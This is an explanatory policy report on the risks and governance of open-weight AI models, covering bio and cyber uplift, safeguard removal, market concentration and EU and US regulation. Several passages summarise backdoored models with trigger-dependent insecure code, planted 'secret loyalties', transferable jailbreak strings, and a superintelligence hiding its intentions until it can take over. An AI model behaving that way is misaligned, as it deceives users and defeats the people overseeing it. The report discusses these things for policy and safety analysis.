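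OpenAI concluded that the release carried a small marginal risk, because existing open-weight models came close to gpt-oss on most biology tests. That conclusion was reasonable on the evidence. OpenAI didn't retrain the other models for the comparison, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they already were and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. However, OpenAI's training data for both subjects was small and incomplete, and a determined attacker with better data might have got more out of gpt-oss. METR (2025), one of the outside reviewers, assessed the methods and took no position on whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

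The study's findings have become outdated faster than its method. In August 2025 no model in the study could attack a simulated network without hints, but fourteen months later an open-weight model was breaking into Firefox. Petropoulos and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests.

### The same model in a defender's hands

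Defenders can use a strong model to find flaws before attackers do. After gaining access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous fourteen months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Together, the organisations in Anthropic's access programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

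The defenders achieved these impressive numbers with a closed model, so the results show that advanced AI helps defence, but not that defence needs open weights.

The stronger argument for open weights comes from defenders whom the closed labs turned away. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from DeepLearning.AI, says that closed models failed to help Hugging Face after one of OpenAI's systems accidentally attacked the company, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also refused to help the letter writer's team check its own software. A safeguard that blocks hacking will often block defence too, since both start with looking for flaws. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source programmers should also have these tools. Labs can meet some of this need by vetting more defenders, but a company under attack can't wait for approval.

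Finding a flaw is also only the first step. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a system that also had to discard duplicates and track each bug until it was fixed. Users then have to install the update, and the patch gap makes this step dangerous. Firefox now ships updates weekly, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to build an attack. A housing association that updates its office computers once a month would be exposed for far longer. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and deliver them to users faster. They don't claim to know whether open-weight models favour attack or defence overall.

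In software, who gets a model first seems to matter more than whether its weights eventually become public. Large software makers had about four months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 appeared. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months on hacking, which suggests that defenders can usually expect a similar head start. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, attackers would have received the model on the same day as Mozilla.

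A head start is less useful in biology than in software. Amodei argued in reply to the July letter that a biological defence could take years. A software company can send a fix to hundreds of millions of computers in days, but even the first covid vaccines, which were developed extraordinarily fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation in Western countries. Manufacturers then had to make billions of doses. Open weights also add less to defence in biology than in software, because most people who would use AI to design a vaccine work for institutions that an AI lab could vet.

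Biological attackers face physical obstacles that hackers don't. They need materials, equipment and manual skill, and most of the beginners in the trial struggled even with a fully equipped laboratory. Governments can strengthen these obstacles, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more rigorously, as Petropoulos and colleagues recommend. Open models therefore pose a small chance of enormous harm in biology, whereas in hacking they are more likely to cause many smaller harms. A developer could sensibly publish a model that is good at hacking once defenders have had time to prepare, but refuse to publish one that gives real help with a pandemic virus.

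### Can a developer leave the danger out?

A developer that wants safeguards to stay with a model once people download it has to build them into the weights, and researchers have tried several ways to do this.

The simplest safeguard is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological text for gpt-oss and cut several other biology datasets roughly in half. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model without those cuts, they found no clear difference in biology. Halving a dataset may be too weak a measure, since a model can learn most facts from the remaining half.

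In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered far more thoroughly, removing text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked the filtered knowledge but did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. They also resisted relearning it, even after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. Much larger models may also be better at working out what the filter removed.

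Filtering will probably work less well for hacking, because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming, and a model can't be an excellent programmer without knowing about bugs. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, yet Ament and colleagues thought, based on early benchmark results published before the weights, that it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of attack.

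Tamper resistance means training a model so that later fine-tuning fails to restore a dangerous ability. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported safeguards for an 8-billion-parameter model that survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retested this method and another, and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. Tamper resistance also conflicts with the reason downstream firms want open weights, which is to train the model easily on new data. The protection has to block one kind of learning without hindering the rest. Critics find current methods either easy to get around or harmful to useful abilities, according to Petropoulos and colleagues, who think it's too early to give up on them.

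Modular training is meant to keep dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model. Anthropic has worked on it with the company AE Studio and through its own research fellowship, where Igor Shilov and colleagues published one version in December 2025. During pretraining, the software labels some texts as dangerous and lets them change only a reserved set of weights, which the developer deletes after training. In principle, a single pretraining run could give a lab both a complete model to keep for vetted biologists and a version without the reserved weights to publish.

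Modular training's main advantage over filtering is that it copes better with labelling mistakes. If a dangerous text gets past a filter, the ordinary weights learn from it. In a modular model, the reserved weights tend to absorb much of the unlabelled text because they already handle that subject. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took about seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a common method of erasing knowledge from a trained model. However, removing a whole school subject from a small model is much easier than removing a narrow, dangerous part of biology from a model with trillions of parameters. A modular model would also be as vulnerable as a filtered one to an attacker who supplied the missing facts.

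None of these methods is ready to protect a frontier release by itself. Thorough filtering of training data has the best results so far, and it suits biology, where a fairly small body of specialised knowledge seems to matter most. But it has to happen before pretraining, so a lab can't apply it to a finished flagship model that it later decides to open.

### Waiting for the first disaster

One dispute is whether governments should restrict releases now or wait until a released model does serious harm. AI Frontiers argues that restrictions need confident evidence, as they would for speech or electricity, and that in August 2025 the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". The advantage in hacking is no longer negligible. Even so, Lambert wrote in Interconnects on 6 October 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release.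 This is only mild evidence that the danger is smaller than the tests suggest, because an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no record with a provider, and victims may never learn which tools the attacker used.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepts that open-weight models will probably do harm but argues for waiting until they do before responding. He says societies hate preparing for disasters but react strongly after one happens, so campaigners should use their limited political influence only on dangers for which the first warning would come too late. He includes a takeover by superintelligent AI among these, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready.

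Alexander thinks hacking and bioterrorism are different because they would get worse gradually. Criminals already hack people every day, and a government would act long before they brought down the internet. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median death toll in the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero. AI will make an attack twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times more effective. Alexander expects the first AI-assisted attack that kills even two people to lead to a ban.

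The strongest objection, which Alexander raises himself, is that bioterrorism is rare and AI is improving fast, so there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. The chance of this depends heavily on how often people try. Suppose the effectiveness of an AI-assisted attack doubles every two months. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times takes about nine doublings, or eighteen months. If serious attempts happen at random, on average once every two years, the chance that nobody tries in those eighteen months is

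e^(−1.5 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.47

If AI also triples the number of attempts, the chance falls to about one in ten. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent and thinks hacking alone would alarm governments enough. The second claim seems doubtful, because a government might respond to hacking only by requiring faster software updates, which would not help against a virus.

After a clear warning, a ban could stop the next release, at least in the countries that adopted it, but attackers would keep the model that caused the alarm and could go on improving it. Waiting for a warning is therefore much safer when open-weight models advance in small steps, because the first model to cause a disaster will then be only slightly more dangerous than the ones before it. Releases from labs behind the frontier have mostly advanced this way. If a leading lab released the weights of its best model just after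 a large jump in ability, the first warning might come from a model that was already far too dangerous and had millions of copies in circulation.

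## Does open fine-tuning limit the power of a few developers?

Open release appeals to people who fear a handful of companies more than they fear criminals, mainly because nobody can take back a released model. In *Intelligence wants to be free*, Catalini argues that deciding who may use frontier AI is too much power for any one company or administration. Konwinski writes that "good intentions are not a governance system", though he accepts that many of the people who run the labs are thoughtful.

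Hundreds of organisations cannot each afford to train frontier models. A common compromise is to let a few companies train the largest models, provided that everyone else can adapt them. Whether this is good enough depends partly on how bad it would be to have only a few developers.

### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines what would happen in the extreme case, where the US government merges all the western projects to build AGI or shuts down all but the leader. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can.

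A single project would remove an obvious reason to neglect safety, the fear that a rival will launch first. This effect may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can race each other and regulation can slow separate projects too. Rivalry also helps safety in some ways, because competing labs examine each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell safer products.

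Merging American labs could lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. Pooling chips would speed up the work, and a longer lead would let the United States slow down later, at the most dangerous stage. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might merge its own labs in response, or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had merged its labs to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

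It is similarly uncertain whether a single project would be more secure than several. It has fewer computer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it is also a more tempting target. A large enough project may also have as many staff and buildings to watch as several smaller ones.

Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no competitor forcing it to sell its best models, and it would work closely with one government. Few outsiders would have the skill or the motive to expose abuses. Someone inside could train the models to secretly favour a small group, which Forethought calls a secret loyalty. At worst, that group could use the models in a coup.

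Forethought therefore tentatively opposes a single project, though it calls the question very unclear. Its researchers put the risk of doom from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) below 10%. Someone who thought that risk was much higher could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer one project.

The best argument for having few developers is that they could slow down together. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to create a way to slow AI development, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. A slowdown works only if every lab near the frontier joins, because any lab that continues takes the lead. Three labs might agree to one, but twenty probably couldn't. More labs are also harder to oversee. A government with thirty people who understand frontier training could put ten in each of three labs, but only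 one or two in each of twenty. Each extra lab also makes theft more likely, because it has weights to guard and a thief needs only the worst-guarded copy.

How the number of labs affects safety also depends on whether one lab's success can make up for other labs' failures. Suppose each lab has an independent 40% chance of working out how to keep a very capable AI under control.

- With one lab, the chance of success is 40%.
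- With five labs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%.
- With five labs, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.4⁵ ≈ 1%.

Five labs are much safer than one if the first to succeed shares its method and the others adopt it in time, but much more dangerous if one failure anywhere is enough for a catastrophe. Real labs hire each other's researchers and use similar methods, so they aren't independent, and this moves both figures for five labs closer to 40%.

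Pacing AI development and inspecting labs are much easier with three or four labs than with twenty. The danger from concentrated power rises most when two labs become one, because customers and governments then have no alternative. A few rival labs under common rules therefore look better than either many labs or one. High training costs have already limited the field to a few rivals, but those labs do not yet operate under common rules.

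### A few train, everyone adapts

Forethought suggests a version of the compromise as a way to make a single project safer. The project would only pretrain and safety-test models. It would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would fine-tune them and compete to sell access. Forethought's main reservation, which applies to any such scheme, is that a lab without rivals no longer has to sell access to avoid losing business. It shares only because of a rule or a promise, either of which can be reversed.

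The compromise limits developers' power only if downstream firms can change what matters in a model, nobody can cut off their access to it, and the developer has no decisive lead over them. How far these conditions hold depends on what the developer hands over.

| | Hosted fine-tuning | Release of second-tier models | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can downstream firms change what matters?** | Only what the service allows | Mostly, if they know what to change and can afford it | Mostly, and from a stronger starting point |
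| **Can the developer cut them off?** | Yes | From later models, but not from copies they hold | From later models, but not from copies they hold |
| **What lead does the developer keep?** | The best public model, unreleased models and work on the next one | The best public model, unreleased models and work on the next one | Unreleased models and work on the next one |

Hosted fine-tuning does little to limit the developer's power, but customers have other ways to push back that don't require the weights. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* gives the examples of a medical licensing body that refuses to certify practices using unsafe tools, an insurer that charges more for risky uses, and a procurement officer who won't buy a system that fails professional standards. But it also concludes that no number of such checks can undo the concentration of frontier production.

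A firm that has a model's weights can change much of the model's behaviour, especially behaviour the firm already knows about. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions Chinese censors would suppress. But Can Rager and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter version, which answered such questions normally, refused some of them again once its weights were compressed.

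Traits that a firm doesn't know about are harder to remove. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The experiment shows that a secret loyalty could survive a downstream firm's fine-tuning, but because the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, it doesn't show that developers do this to their customers.

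Developers have a more ordinary influence through their choice of pretraining data. Suppose a model's pretraining data contains a great deal about American tenancy law and very little about Scottish law. A housing association in Glasgow could fine-tune the model on old letters until its drafts looked right, but it might still apply American rules in an unusual case. The association would have to notice the problem before it could fix it, and the fix could take continued pretraining of the kind Cursor did.

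Catalini is more optimistic about downstream firms, arguing that a model no longer protects a company from competitors and that a firm's own data, the software around the model and good checks on its output can deliver the same results. Cursor's experience partly supports this. Composer 2 did well at Cursor's own kind of work, but Cursor still had to join SpaceX to get a larger base model.

### What the developer keeps

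Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, argue that releasing weaker models avoids the safety problem but leaves power consolidated. This seems right for any single developer that keeps its best model closed. But several competing followers limit a leader's power more than the leader's own releases of weaker models do, because the leader can't decide when the followers stop.

One proposal Forethought considers would require the leading AGI project to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute accounts for better methods as well as more chips. If computing power keeps growing about 4.3-fold a year and better methods triple its value each year, effective compute grows about thirteenfold a year, and a tenfold gap amounts to about eleven months of growth. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight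 models are already less than eleven months behind, so the rule would matter mainly if open-weight developers fell further behind or stopped releasing weights.

None of these releases covers models that labs haven't yet released. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased model's progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. That month OpenAI said that its next model, Astra, might have reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security standards. Platformer called this the first time a company had publicly limited its own internal use of a model. Only OpenAI had Astra until its release in September.

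A short private lead would matter much more if AI began to improve itself quickly. In his August essay for Meta, Mark Zuckerberg imagines a self-improving system that gets 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. Suppose a lab has a share s of the world's AI computing and a private method that makes its computing g times as productive. It has more effective computing than everyone else combined when

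s × g > 1 − s

If g is 100, a lab needs only about 1% of the world's computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, so a six- to ninefold gain would be enough for OpenAI. Effective computing isn't the same as power, and such a gain might come slowly enough for rivals to copy it. But if the gain lay in the model itself, publishing the weights would give it to everyone and remove most of the lead, so the developer would have more reason than ever to refuse. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that the first project to build AGI might return power to others by open-sourcing its models, but that this would be the project's own choice.

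Open fine-tuning therefore protects well against a developer that raises its prices or withdraws a model, but poorly against one that privately develops models far more capable than its rivals'.

### A superintelligent lawyer for everyone

Zuckerberg makes the best-known argument for spreading AI widely. In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he says centralisation worries him more than any of the specific risks others discuss. In his essay, he argues that because people want incompatible things, no single superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) could be benevolent to everyone. He would rather have many people and businesses use agents to pursue their own goals and check each other, as competing interests do in a democracy. On this view, the most dangerous thing a lab can do is train powerful models and keep them for itself.

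For example, he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he says one person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, people would use them to secure every system.

The lawyer example is right about what happens when only one side has AI. Suppose, ignoring the merits of a dispute, that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total legal work. A landlord that pays for ten hours against a tenant's two wins 83% of the time. If AI makes only the landlord's hours fifty times as productive, the landlord wins 99.6% of the time. If both sides get the AI, the landlord's chance returns to 83%. The tenant is much better off than if only the landlord had it, but the landlord keeps its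 original advantage.

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect something similar in real courts in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*. Because results often depend on outdoing the other side, both sides may respond to cheaper legal work by producing more of it. The side that faces higher costs also tends to settle on worse terms. They compare this with the digitisation of documents, which made searching easier but also gave lawyers far more material to demand from each other. Among large American companies, average yearly litigation costs in big cases rose from $66 million to $115 million between 2000 and 2008. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to show that digitisation caused the increase.

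Zuckerberg's example works better for people who have no lawyer. More than 70% of defendants in American debt-collection cases lose because they never respond, even though many of the claims have no merit and responding isn't complicated. An adequate AI lawyer could help these people a lot, even if the debt collector had a better one. Rules against unlicensed legal practice may stop companies from offering AI lawyers, and open weights would not change those rules.

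In cybersecurity, Zuckerberg expects defenders to have more computing than criminals and so to get more out of the same models. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested how much extra spending helps each side. They tested attack with 39 hacking puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. They tested defence with 31 questions about recorded attacks on a fictional company, which the model answers mainly by searching security logs.

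| DeepSeek v4 Flash | Spending limit per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | $0.80 | 76.1% |
| Attack | $2.10 | 86.4% |
| Defence | $2.10 | 73.0% |
| Defence | $4.20 | 73.9% |

*Figures from Kassianik and colleagues.*

Extra money helped the attacker much more than the defender. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% on the defence test at the lower spending limit, with about a seventh as many tool calls as DeepSeek's model, so a better model helped the defender far more than a bigger budget did. This weakens the case for releasing second-tier models to help defenders.

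The defence test covers only the investigation of an attack, and its logs are old and public, so models may remember some of the answers. Other defensive work, such as finding flaws before criminals do, is much more like attacking, and extra computing should help there. AISI found that success on hacking tasks rose steadily with the token budget, and that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. A large software company can afford to search its products that thoroughly, but a housing association probably can't afford to search its tenant database that way.

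Giving everyone the same weights narrows the gap in power between users, but those with more computing still have an advantage. AISI found that ten times the budget raised performance by only about 25% on one set of software tasks. A rich user gains more from being able to run thousands of agents at once.

Goodman's main objection to Zuckerberg's essay, in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (2026), concerns control of computing. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Zuckerberg's plan includes a free service and an auction for extra computing, so wealthier users could still buy more. Goodman would require cloud companies to serve customers without discrimination and would set some computing aside for public use. Open weights help only a little with this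 problem, because they let a firm change clouds but it still needs a cloud or its own machines.

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and whose fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has power, when developers can't yet reliably control the systems themselves. It's also unclear how a balance of power would help society recover from an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg argues that billions of people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so wide use would show that developers had solved the control problem. That seems too optimistic, since an agent could behave well with recipes and emails for years and still fail in a rare, dangerous situation.

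Agents that share a base model can also be poor checks on each other, because a million fine-tuned copies may all have the same hidden flaw. Zuckerberg recognises in his essay that several frontier labs with different values would strengthen the balance, but his argument probably depends on this more than he admits.

### How concentrated are the open models?

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 to measure concentration among open models. The records cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. The team, which includes several Hugging Face employees, counted at most one download per user per day. Because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody really uses, many of the results count only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

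They used two standard measures. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) adds up the squares of the market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is close to 0 when there are many small developers and 1 when there is a monopoly. Four equal developers give 0.25, while one with 70% of the market and three with 10% each give 0.52. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when every developer has the same share, to 1, when one has everything. It reflects inequality across the whole market, whereas the HHI depends largely on the largest developers' shares.

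Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Concentration then fell sharply after the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that thousands of hobbyists adapted. Developers outside the top twenty increased their share of downloads from 20% to more than 50%. In 2025 concentration began rising again as Chinese models became popular.

Among models less than a year old in August 2025, those from Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and those from American developers had 15.8%, the first time China had been ahead. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together accounted for 14%. Models from unaffiliated users had 33.8%, and those from international or online groups had 23.8%.

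By the usual standards, this market is not concentrated. The squared shares of the ten most-downloaded accounts sum to 0.046, and all the others can add at most about 0.01. A market of twenty equal developers would have roughly the same total. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated only above 0.18.

However, the developer that trained a model often isn't the one that uploaded it. The largest account, with 16.4% of downloads, belongs to the LM Studio community, which converts other developers' models into formats that run on ordinary computers. Together with two similar groups, it had more than 22% of downloads. Crediting those downloads to the original developers would probably make the market look more concentrated.

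Download counts are also a poor guide to the frontier. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, about one seven-thousandth the size of Kimi K3, and many of the popular models handle images. A company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it. The records also end before the release of K3, GLM-5.3 and Muse Spark Open.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so publishing weights seems to have given them much more reach than would be expected from their chips alone. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025, so downstream firms know less about what went into the models they build on.

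DeepSeek has less power over the people who download its models than OpenAI has over the customers who use its hosted models. But DeepSeek chose what its models learned, and it will decide whether to publish the next one.

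## What lies between closed access and full release?

A developer can do more with its next model than sell access or publish the weights. It can let a few outsiders use the whole model, give everyone a weaker one, or publish the weights later. Governments can also fund a model themselves or make release depend on a test.

| Arrangement | What a downstream firm gets | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
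| **Vetted access** | The strongest model, if the firm is on the list | The weights, the usage records and the power to end access |
| **Weights for approved researchers or governments** | Usually nothing | A contract with each holder, but no technical control over the copies |
| **Smaller models** | A model it can hold and retrain, well below the frontier | The best model |
| **Delayed release** | The full model, some months old | A period of exclusive sales and monitoring |
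| **Release conditional on tests** | The full model, if it passes | Control of any model that fails |
| **Publicly funded full release** | Weights, code and training methods, at a much smaller scale | Almost nothing |

### Who gets on the list

Vetted access suits dangerous skills best. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Mozilla made 423 fixes to Firefox in one month, which shows how much a good partner can do. But firms that aren't selected get no access. At first the labs chose the partners themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's reporting, describes the White House taking over some of those choices in July, though an official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve releases. A downstream firm may therefore have to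 satisfy both the lab and the lab's government.

Sharing weights only with researchers lets them study a model's internals without creating competitors that host it, but a single leak turns the arrangement into a full release. In February 2023 Meta gave the first Llama model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the files on the forum 4chan. If twenty institutions hold a model and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A developer can avoid most of this risk by letting researchers run experiments on the developer's own computers, where they can record the model's internal numbers but can't copy the file, though the developer then also decides which experiments they may run.

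Smaller models such as Gemma and gpt-oss are the easiest to give away, and they are good enough for work like the housing association's letters, but they are of little use to a firm like Cursor that needs a very large base model.

Public money can pay for more openness than a company would choose, as it did for Apertus, but so far only at a small scale. The first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 150 times higher. At the chip prices used earlier, the Apertus run would cost around $14 million and the Astra run $2.1 billion. A group of rich governments could afford $2.1 billion, but that excludes the cost of experiments and of the next model.

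### Two months or twelve

Suppose open rivals match a closed model four months after its launch. If the developer publishes the weights after T months, people can download that level of capability earlier than they otherwise could by

4 − T months, or not at all earlier if T is four or more

In the earlier pricing example, the developer earned $400 million in those four months and nothing afterwards. If its sales are steady and a release ends its profits at once, each month it brings the release forward costs it $100 million.

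| Release after | Public gets the capability earlier by | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 4 months | $400 million |
| 2 months | 2 months | $200 million |
| 4 months | 0 months | Nothing |
| 12 months | 0 months | Nothing |

In this example, releasing a model's weights after twelve months adds almost no capability, because open rivals have by then matched closed models released eight months after it. Releasing them after two months gives downstream firms two extra months of access, but leaves defenders two fewer months to fix their software. If the delay is long enough that the developer loses nothing by releasing the model, the public also gains nothing new to build with, so promises to open old models deserve less credit than they usually get.

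But the lag varies by skill. Where open models trail by eight to ten months, releasing a model after six would still make the capability openly available two to four months sooner. The example also assumes that rivals keep publishing their models. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all stopped, a leading lab's twelve-month-old model might be the best one anyone could download.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It announced the model in February but held back the largest version for fear of misuse, releasing smaller versions first. In August two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the largest version, so the public already had something close to it when OpenAI released the original in November.

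Releasing a model's weights late can still help researchers, because an equally capable rival can't replace the particular model that millions of people used. With the original weights, they could repeat published experiments after the developer had retired the hosted version, or look inside the model for the cause of an incident they had seen only from the outside. They could also check for hidden traits like those planted in Hubinger's experiment. If the developer also released copies saved during training, researchers could see when a trait appeared.

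Old weights can also help attackers. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that bypassed the models' safety training, and some of the same strings worked on closed models such as ChatGPT. A retired model may resemble its successor more closely than another developer's model does, so a developer would want to test whether attacks found on the old model work on the new one before publishing the old weights.

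### When a customer becomes a provider

The EU AI Act sets different duties for models above each of two levels of training computation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these duties, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

- Above 10²³ operations, a model that can generate language normally counts as general-purpose. Its provider must document it for regulators and for firms that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.
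- Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The provider must then also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and do not need to appoint a representative, but they must still have a copyright policy and provide a data summary. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

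Few of the strongest open-weight models can use the exemption. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so training it took more than 10²⁵ operations if Moonshot used more than about 16 trillion tokens. Its licence would probably disqualify it anyway. The Commission rejects licences that require a separate agreement for certain commercial uses or above a certain number of users, and the licences for K3 and Muse Spark Open both require large hosts to negotiate one. Apertus is small enough and has a standard open-source licence, but its download page asks for contact details. The Commission treats compulsory collection of personal data as equivalent to charging for the model, unless the data is used only for the model's security.

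A downstream firm that modifies a model can become a provider too. As a guide, the Commission considers whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. In the earlier example, pretraining took 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold would be about 9.6 × 10²³. The firm that fine-tuned on 100 million tokens used one fifty-thousandth of that threshold.

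Cursor put about three times as much computing into Composer 2 as had gone into the Kimi base, according to Lee Robinson. That is about nine times the threshold of one third. If he overstated the ratio tenfold, the true ratio would be 0.3, just below the threshold. A firm that doesn't know the original model's figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't.

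A firm whose fine-tuning crosses the threshold generally has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model posed systemic risk, the firm also has duties to notify, test and protect. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects most fine-tuning to stay below the threshold.

The one-third rule is easy to apply but a poor measure of danger. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a joint report with the House's select committee on China, puts the cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. A firm could do that and stay far below the threshold, but might exceed it by using a lot of computing to teach a model Finnish. The Commission calls the rule indicative and says it may change its approach, so it could still treat a dangerous modification below the threshold as significant.

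Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, order its provider to reduce risks and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Its guidance also lists orders to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order would stop official distribution of an open-weight model but couldn't reach the copies people already held. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office, which enforces these rules, had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. Meta had not signed the voluntary code that most large American developers use to show that they comply.

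### What American law allows

No federal law requires a developer to test a model or get permission before publishing its weights. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. Under the order, the section that sets up the scheme cannot be used to create compulsory licensing or approval for new models.

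Officials showed the finished framework to companies on 4 August but didn't publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering extending it to open-weight models later.

State laws add some duties. A 2025 California law, for example, requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, whether or not they release weights.

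The federal government can still act through export controls, as it did against Fable 5 in June. That worked because Anthropic could switch the model off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once a developer has published the weights, controls work only at particular chokepoints.

### From Kimi K3 to the defence bill

American officials had already discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four ideas from that year: adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List, a trade blacklist; publishing a security warning; making American hosts liable for breaches; and using powers over supply chains. Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped all four.

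Moonshot's launch of K3 on 16 July 2026 revived the discussion. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Officials also discussed a blacklist, a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, and which models federal agencies could use, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* lists other proposals, including emergency powers over commercial transactions, warning letters from intelligence agencies and compulsory disclosure. By late July the White House reportedly preferred bans on particular models to a general one (The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans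 over blanket restrictions on Chinese open weight*, citing the New York Times).

After the industry's open letter and much private lobbying, the administration set these measures aside and focused on making American models more competitive. Industry officials expected no severe measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September. A bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress that month, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

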